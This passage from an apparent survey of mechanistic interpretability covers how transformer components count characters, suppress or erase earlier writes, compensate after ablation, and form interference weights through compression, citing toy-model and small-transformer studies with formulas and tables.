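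A single head of this kind gives an ambiguous result. One head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several heads in the same layer with different rotations, so each head's output changes most over a different range. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but the sum across heads traces a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Haiku computes the original character count in much the same way. Five heads in the first layer each write roughly along one direction, and the sum of their outputs predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

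To decide whether the next word fits, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the word's length in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Because these subspaces barely overlap, the sum of the two vectors preserves both values, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the account by changing hidden states. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace affected the loss greatly only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, replacing the average vector for 42 with that of another count changed the predicted probability of a line break. They also inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended partly to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

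### Distinguishing a quantity from an inherited circle

Word co-occurrence can produce both circles and ripples, so neither proves that a model calculates with a quantity. Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes by assuming that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the things they name, such as the number of months or years. The slowest waves produce the circle, and faster waves add the ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the $n$th wave has an amplitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how slowly it falls off. Historical years form a rippled curve even in word vectors computed only from co-occurrence, which perform no calculation. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from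 the relations between musical chords.

Periodic structure in number vectors is also weak evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word vectors they examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same data and tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM stayed at chance. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. They also replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies. The peaks remained, but classification fell to chance.

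A more direct test is to move a hidden state between two known values and check whether the model behaves as if the quantity were between them. Engels and colleagues suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3° for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

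They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the hidden state up to halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the hidden state equally far along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the hidden state towards the centre of the circle, without turning it from one day towards the other.

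The result of this test depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected from seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother because little computation remained to amplify or suppress the differences. A smooth response to a late change is therefore poor evidence for a continuous quantity. Weekdays may also be unusually discrete, since there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

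## How attention heads and MLP layers reinforce or cancel one another's writes

The attention heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku each add a rough signal to the residual stream, and these signals sum to a precise one. Heads and MLP neurons in other models also write along shared directions, sometimes with the same sign and sometimes with opposite signs. Some of the opposing writes may cancel only because their directions happen to overlap, but others depend on an earlier write and remove it.

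### Measuring a write

A write is the vector that a component, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer, adds to the residual stream. One way to measure its effect is by its cosine with the current hidden state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) interprets a positive cosine as strengthening existing features, a negative one as erasing them, and one near zero as adding something new. The size of the write matters too. If a write is a tenth as long as the hidden state and has a cosine of −0.3 with it, it removes only 3% of the hidden state.

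Another way is to measure how much a write changes the model's score for an output token, called the token's logit. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output direction $u_t$, and its logit is the dot product of the normalised final hidden state with $u_t$. Since the hidden state is a sum of writes, the logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_c c\cdot u_t$$

Here $c$ runs over all writes, $S$ is the divisor of the final normalisation, and $u_t$ includes the learned gain. Each term is the direct effect of one component. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, leaves out any effect a write has by changing what later components do.

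Neither measurement shows why a write is negative. Removing the earlier write can help distinguish two explanations. If the two directions overlap only because many features share the stream, the later write should stay the same. If the later component detects the earlier write and cancels it, the later write should shrink. This cancellation may still not be useful to the model, so an experimenter who wants to show that it is has to block only the cancellation and check that the model's loss rises.

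### Weak signals that add up to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject, "the Colosseum", suggests "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation, "is in the country of", suggests "Italy" and "Spain". If the subject and relation each add 1 to the logits of the words they suggest, "Italy" gets 2, while "Rome" and "Spain" get 1 each.

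To separate the two sources, they used the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their direct effect on the correct answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries.
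- Mixed heads draw on both sources.
- MLP layers raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

Most of these components could not select the answer on their own. Some subject heads raise the logit for "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that their output does not depend on the subject.

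Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 get a positive total. The bias turns the sum into a logical AND, as a bias did for "Beatles" and its context in the Wikipedia autoencoder.

The researchers describe the contributions as interfering constructively at the correct answer. Several components write along the same token's direction, so their contributions can add up without different features overlapping. The researchers suggest that combining several simple circuits is easier for models than building one long one, and that small scores for wrong answers have little effect after the softmax. The prompts were short, and the researchers kept only those for which the correct answer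 was already among the model's ten most likely tokens, so the results describe how recall succeeds but not why it fails.

### Heads that suppress a prediction

Some heads consistently lower the logit of a token that earlier components have predicted. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) traced this behaviour to head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

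They tested this account on the head's weights, using an idealised input for each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, a prediction of the token made the head attend most strongly to an occurrence of that token. For 84.70%, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

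Crowding is a poor explanation for the head's behavior, because an accidental overlap between directions would not match nearly every token with itself. The head also lowers the model's overall loss, but which problem it solves is less clear. McDougall and colleagues found that it reduces overconfidence, and that it makes predictions less confident while most heads make them more confident, so it may have formed to calibrate confidence. Or it may have formed to stop earlier heads from copying words indiscriminately, with better calibration as a side effect. It may also correct a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

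McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether suppression develops alongside copying during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides evidence on this from three Pythia models. Its test sentences name two people, repeat one name, and stop where the other name should follow. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the correct name to the repeated one in only 31.7% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the correct name's logit by 0.804 relative to the repeated name's.

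The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at this point:

| Training stage, 160M model | Attention to the repeated name | Head's direct projection onto that name |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model. The difference between the logits of the correct and repeated names rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the improvement the model made by the end of training. In the larger models, the same transplant recovered 68% and 41%.

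This order fits the idea that suppression corrects indiscriminate copying. Overconfidence seems a less likely cause on this task, because the early model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%. But the order doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that showing this would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

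### Heads that erase earlier writes

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear directions in the residual stream so that later components can reuse them. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a possible case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

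$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means $a$ contains all of the output, and a negative ratio means $a$ opposes it. For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio in the residual stream was about 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of head 2's output.

As a control, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the erasing heads' value inputs, which determine what a head copies from each token. The ratio in the stream then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the earlier write rather than on fixed directions that happen to overlap. The experiment does not show that the erasure makes room for later features. To test that, one could block the erasure and measure whether later features along the same directions become harder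 to read.

Erasure can also make direct logit attribution misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and part of that prediction is attributed to the first-layer head. But the head's attributed contribution stayed the same when the experimenters replaced its input with unrelated text from 300 random samples. Its output happened to align with the direction for "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and later heads removed much of it. Across random text, the contributions of the writing and erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's attributed contribution.

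### Neurons that enrich or deplete what they read

In many current models, an MLP neuron has two reading directions, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$, and one writing direction. For a normalised hidden state $x$, its write is

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose that all directions have length one, the Swish factor is $g$, and the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is $c$. If we ignore normalisation, the neuron multiplies the readout along $w_{\text{in}}$ by $1+gc$. With $g=0.5$, a cosine of 0.8 raises the readout by 40%, and a cosine of −0.8 lowers it by 40%. The same holds for negative readouts, which move away from zero in the first case and towards it in the second.

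Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call these two types enrichment and depletion neurons. They computed the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ from the weights of 12 models, and in every model the median was positive in early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read (a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value), and the share reached half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons enrich one direction when a separate gate condition holds. The cosines were rarely close to 1, so the neurons usually add something related to what they read, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland", rather than just amplifying it.

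One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B might correct errors caused by crowding, by cancelling interference between features. It often lowers "again" before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps to keep the model from predicting a similar word in their place. It also raises "again" in contexts with no apparent connection to the word, where the stream has a negative readout for it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this negative readout is interference from unrelated features, which the neuron reduces. To test this, one could remove the suspected interfering features and check whether the neuron becomes inactive, then remove the neuron and check whether predictions get worse. Gerstner and Schütze leave ablations to future work, and chose this neuron because it looked interpretable.

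### Layer outputs across depth

Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle, it switched sharply to positive. From there on, the outputs were also much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

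Layer-skipping experiments support the idea that layers change function around the middle of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half for earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens, although second-half layers were as important as earlier layers for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. The 2025 follow-up *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* extends the measurement to more models and datasets and uses the change from negative to positive as one estimate of how much depth a model uses.

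The cosine and the neuron weights measure different things, so these signs don't necessarily contradict the weights, by which neurons mostly enrich in early-middle layers and tend towards depletion at the end. Suppose the hidden state is $(10, 1)$ and a layer writes $(-1, 0.5)$. The cosine is −0.85, yet the second feature grows by half. A large component of the stream can dominate the cosine and hide what happens to smaller ones. The weights do not show how often or how strongly each neuron is active, and they leave out attention. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition complicates their interpretation and that the cosine misses new features when a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening others.

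Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of different layers with one another instead of with the whole stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of consecutive layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or had positive cosines. Attention outputs tended to reinforce one another, while MLP outputs opposed both the preceding MLP output and the preceding attention output, so the MLPs seem to cause most of the cancellation.

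Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, which is too small to explain the cancellation. Layers might still share a few common directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired real outputs drawn independently from each layer. A typical case of cancellation was still about three standard deviations from the value this comparison predicts. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%, so it is learned.

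Another experiment scaled one layer's output in the input to the next layer, from zero to twice its normal size. As the scale increased, the cosine between the next layer's output and the original write became more negative, roughly in proportion. At zero, some layers, mainly early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing output. The next layer's output therefore depends on the previous write.

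A linear approximation of the next layer showed that it cancels some directions in the previous layer's write and reinforces others. Among the directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output, many had a response near −1, meaning the next layer cancels them completely, and another group had a response near +0.5, meaning it reinforces them by half. For pairs of layers without the pattern, the responses clustered around zero. The top directions accounted for only somewhat more than 15% of the output's variance, so the rest may behave differently.

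Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit. When a model reads the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. Cancellation was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and it increased with the length of the preceding text. But the researchers did not test their explanation directly. GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern, so transformers can work without it. The researchers propose training models whose architecture reduces the cancellation. If the loss fell, the cancellation would more likely be a drawback of the usual architecture than an efficient way to compute.

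### Compensation after ablation

Researchers often estimate a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, its average, or its output on another prompt. Cancellation makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a head raises the correct token's logit by 1 and a later neuron lowers it by 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure.

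A different kind of compensation occurs when another component takes over the missing function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the predicted token, while late MLP layers suppressed that token less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so training with missing components cannot explain the effect.

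Telling the two kinds of compensation apart requires comparing each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation. A negative effect that moves towards zero indicates less erasure, and a positive effect that grows indicates a replacement. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on the task with repeated names to two suppression heads, which had less to suppress once the copying heads were ablated.

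Normalisation can compensate even if no later head or neuron changes its output. Removing a head that points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream makes the hidden state shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number $S'$ instead of $S$, which enlarges the contributions of all remaining components. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the correct token's logit for a head in the last layer as

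$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and logits are relative to the average over all tokens. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the change is $0.02\times10-1.02\times0.5=-0.31$ instead of −0.5. With $S/S'=1.06$, the logit rises by 0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to help.

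Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zero. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they consider this figure rough because compensation varies greatly between tokens.

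Rescaling causes this part of the compensation, so it is not evidence of a backup mechanism. Holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation removes this effect, and any compensation that remains must come from changes in later heads and MLP layers.

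## Connections between features that exist only because of compression

Ablation shows what a component does on particular inputs. Many interpretability researchers would rather learn how a model works from its weights, which are the same for every input, so they look at virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one component on another through the residual stream, and is calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. Because the stream has few dimensions, some virtual weights are large even though the connection is useless or harmful.

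### Why a narrow stream creates extra connections

If a source writes along $w_j$ and a target reads along $v_i$, the virtual weight between them is $w_j \cdot v_i$, the same overlap that causes cross-talk in a readout. With many sources and targets, the virtual weights form a large matrix, but its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions in the stream.

Take three features that should each raise the logit of one word and leave the other two words alone. The correct table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which requires three dimensions. In a stream with two, no choice of directions produces it. Among the tables closest to it in squared error, the one that treats all three features alike is

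$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & -1/3\\ -1/3 & 2/3 & -1/3\\ -1/3 & -1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

Six connections are not part of what the model is meant to compute. They appear even though the three features are perfectly clean, so a better method of finding features would not remove them.

The size of a connection is a poor guide to whether it matters. Two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.06. But if a source connects to 4,096 possible output tokens, the largest accidental overlap will be about 0.23, which would rank above a useful connection with a weight of 0.2.

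### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such connections in the tied ReLU autoencoder from 2022. They treat it as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. The diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are then the real weights, and the off-diagonal entries are by-products of compression, which they call "interference weights". They call the overlap of connections "weight superposition".

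Their basic network has 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature has a 2% chance of being present. They trained it twice from different random seeds and plotted the weights of one network against those of the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared how features in two small language models affected the output tokens.

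In this network the real weights are easy to spot because they are larger. To create a harder case, the researchers replaced copying with a random sparse table of connections between 128 features and compressed it into 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference, which give different results for some weights. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, the value it would have without compression. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss.

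Suppose a feature's connection to its own output should be 1 but is only 0.7. The connection contains interference of −0.3 if interference is defined as the difference from the ideal. If it is defined by the effect on the loss, the connection is a real weight, because removing it would make the output worse. The two definitions also give different results for correlated features. In a network that only has to copy words, the ideal connection from "December" to "Christmas" is zero, so any overlap between them is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the overlap is useful if it improves the reconstruction of "Christmas" on average.

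Comparing a compressed network with an ideal one also assumes that each compressed weight is the sum of a real part and an interference part. Olah and colleagues have come to doubt this. They give the counterexample of a network that must double two features and stores them as an antipodal pair. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but if the weights of the two original circuits added up in the compressed network, that weight would be 4.

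Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible pairs, too many to test each one by ablation. Olah and colleagues tried stand-ins that need less computation, such as how often a connection is active and how large its average effect is. These looked more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect on the loss they kept than by how many real weights they found. The researchers ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, with low confidence in its claims.

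It is unclear whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights. These connections are a real part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples. That would fit the 2022 toy models, which were vulnerable to such examples.

### A language model small enough to multiply out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer that they trained on English text and code. It has one layer, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters in total. They left out normalisation, so each path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices.

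Since MLP neurons can be polysemantic, they described the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that predicts a layer's output from its input using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs has 4,096 features. At each token they added back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, without attributing it to any weight. They then calculated every virtual weight in the model:

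| Source | Target | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logit | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Transcoder feature | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature | Logit | Residual stream | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position | Logit | Four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position | Transcoder feature | Four attention heads | 83.9 million |
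| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | Four attention heads | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the transformer, so they cannot vary independently. For example, changing the direction of one input token changes all 4,096 of its direct connections to the logits, along with its connections to features and attention scores.

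### "IN" and "utions"

One training text contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high, much as several weak signals add up to "Italy" in factual recall.

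The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. If the direct weights were separate parameters, training would not favor making this one large, because it can only raise the loss. Turner and colleagues conclude that the weight is a side effect of compression. They believe they are the first to demonstrate such a weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss. The example does not depend on the transcoder, since the source and target are both ordinary tokens.

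There is direct evidence that the weight is harmful, but the explanation of its cause rests on an argument about what training would otherwise do. One could test that explanation by continuing to train the virtual weights as separate parameters and checking whether this one shrinks. Olah and colleagues expect interference weights to disappear under such training, but they warn that the result would be hard to interpret, because the expanded model could also learn connections that the compressed one never represented.

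### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A large virtual weight may do almost nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore measure a weight's effectiveness, which is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. The estimate uses Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

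$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the other paths have already made token $j$ very unlikely.

Suppose a source token makes up one in a thousand tokens. A weight of 2 from that token to an output with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of $2\times10^{-9}$. A weight of 0.5 to an output with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of $2\times10^{-5}$, ten thousand times as much.

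Effectiveness does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. For that, the researchers use helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. This is the loss-based definition from the toy model. For weights that lead to a logit, there is an exact formula for the change in loss at one token:

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\left(1-p_j\,(1-e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

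With $w=0.5$, $s=1$ and $p_j=0.2$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.42 if token $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.08 otherwise. The weight therefore lowers the loss on average if token $j$ comes next in more than about 16% of such cases. A positive weight to a token that never comes next, like the weight from "IN" to "utions", raises the loss every time its source is active.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take a lot of text to establish even whether a weight helps or hurts overall. There is no such shortcut for weights that lead to features or attention scores, and the researchers measured only samples of these weights, using a billion tokens.

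The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top-ranked tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

Ranking a feature's weights by size alone sometimes works well. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

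### Two position paths that cancel

For one feature, the size of the input weights is a misleading guide to what activates it. The feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. But its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, and the newline token has only a weak positive weight.

The positions have little effect on the feature because they also reach it through attention, with the opposite sign. Turner and colleagues compared the two inputs at every position in 271 contexts and found a slope of −0.993 with an $r^2$ of 0.912, so on average one more unit from one path comes with almost exactly one unit less from the other. The cancellation is less exact at individual tokens, since this $r^2$ implies that the sum still varies about 30% as much as either path alone. Even at its largest, the combined position input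 is only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

Most of the feature's input comes from attention to other tokens. When the surrounding text contains tokens such as "public" or ");", attention raises the feature's input on both newlines and other whitespace. The other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, which keep the feature inactive there. These negative weights and the newline weight rank highest for effectiveness and helpfulness.

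This is one feature in one small model, so it doesn't show how common such cancellation is. But it points to a problem with scoring weights one at a time. Removing only one of two opposing weights leaves the other uncancelled, so each could appear important even if the pair contributes little.

### How many weights one can remove

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families to see how it relates to effectiveness across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts much more pressure on connections that change the predictions a lot than on those that barely affect them.

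They then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
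| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights raised the loss much more than removing the least effective ones. With 85% of its virtual weights removed, the model still has about 17 times as many of them as it has parameters. Keeping only about 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of parameters, severely damaged the model's predictions.

A more accurate score would probably not make the model much sparser, because many weights would remain even after all the interference was discarded. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Some of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights have a helpful average whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

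The sample had similar numbers of helpful and harmful weights, but the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. For the whole model, 2.43% is about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters. These estimates are sums of the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

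The model also cannot remove harmful connections one at a time, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share. Any change to the actual parameters that removes one virtual weight also changes others, so a harmful connection may be a side effect of several useful ones.

### Reading circuits from weights

A large virtual weight is a reason to investigate a connection, but not evidence that the model uses it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They avoided this problem by drawing attribution graphs, which trace the connections that matter for a single prompt. Such a graph leaves out connections whose source is inactive, but it doesn't describe the model in general.

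Olah and colleagues had suggested that interference weights might be the main obstacle to a general description. After the one-layer study, Turner and colleagues consider removing these weights necessary but not sufficient, because they suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description. Suppose a model had learned that any of 1,000 word endings can precede any of 1,000 word beginnings. This rule takes a million weights between individual tokens, all of them helpful, but only one weight between the categories "word ending" and "word beginning". Turner and colleagues' scores cannot find such categories but could help to recognise a good set, because most of the weights between its categories would be ineffective or harmful.

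Researchers debated the choice of units more widely in late 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and should study a model's own neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few selected groups of MLP neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

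*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

These results concern how many neurons are active and what they represent, so they largely don't address the problem of interference weights. A connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later one still passes through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression similar to superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. If that is right, the virtual weights between neurons would include spurious ones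 even if the neurons themselves were excellent units.

Meanwhile, some large research teams have made complete descriptions of models a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to feasibility, including the need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models no longer write out. The change is therefore only weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible.

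## Measuring interference in trained models and its effect on their behaviour

In a trained language model, researchers cannot calculate the error from interference as they do in toy models. They can measure overlaps between directions whose meaning they know, such as the output directions of tokens, and estimate other features with sparse autoencoders. They can also check whether a network makes the mistakes they would expect from its overlaps.

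### Overlaps between token directions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats tokens as features and measures the overlaps between their output directions, which can be read from a model's weights. It covers models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. With every direction rescaled to length one, the mean squared overlap was roughly $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions therefore about halves this value, from 0.00024 to 0.00012.

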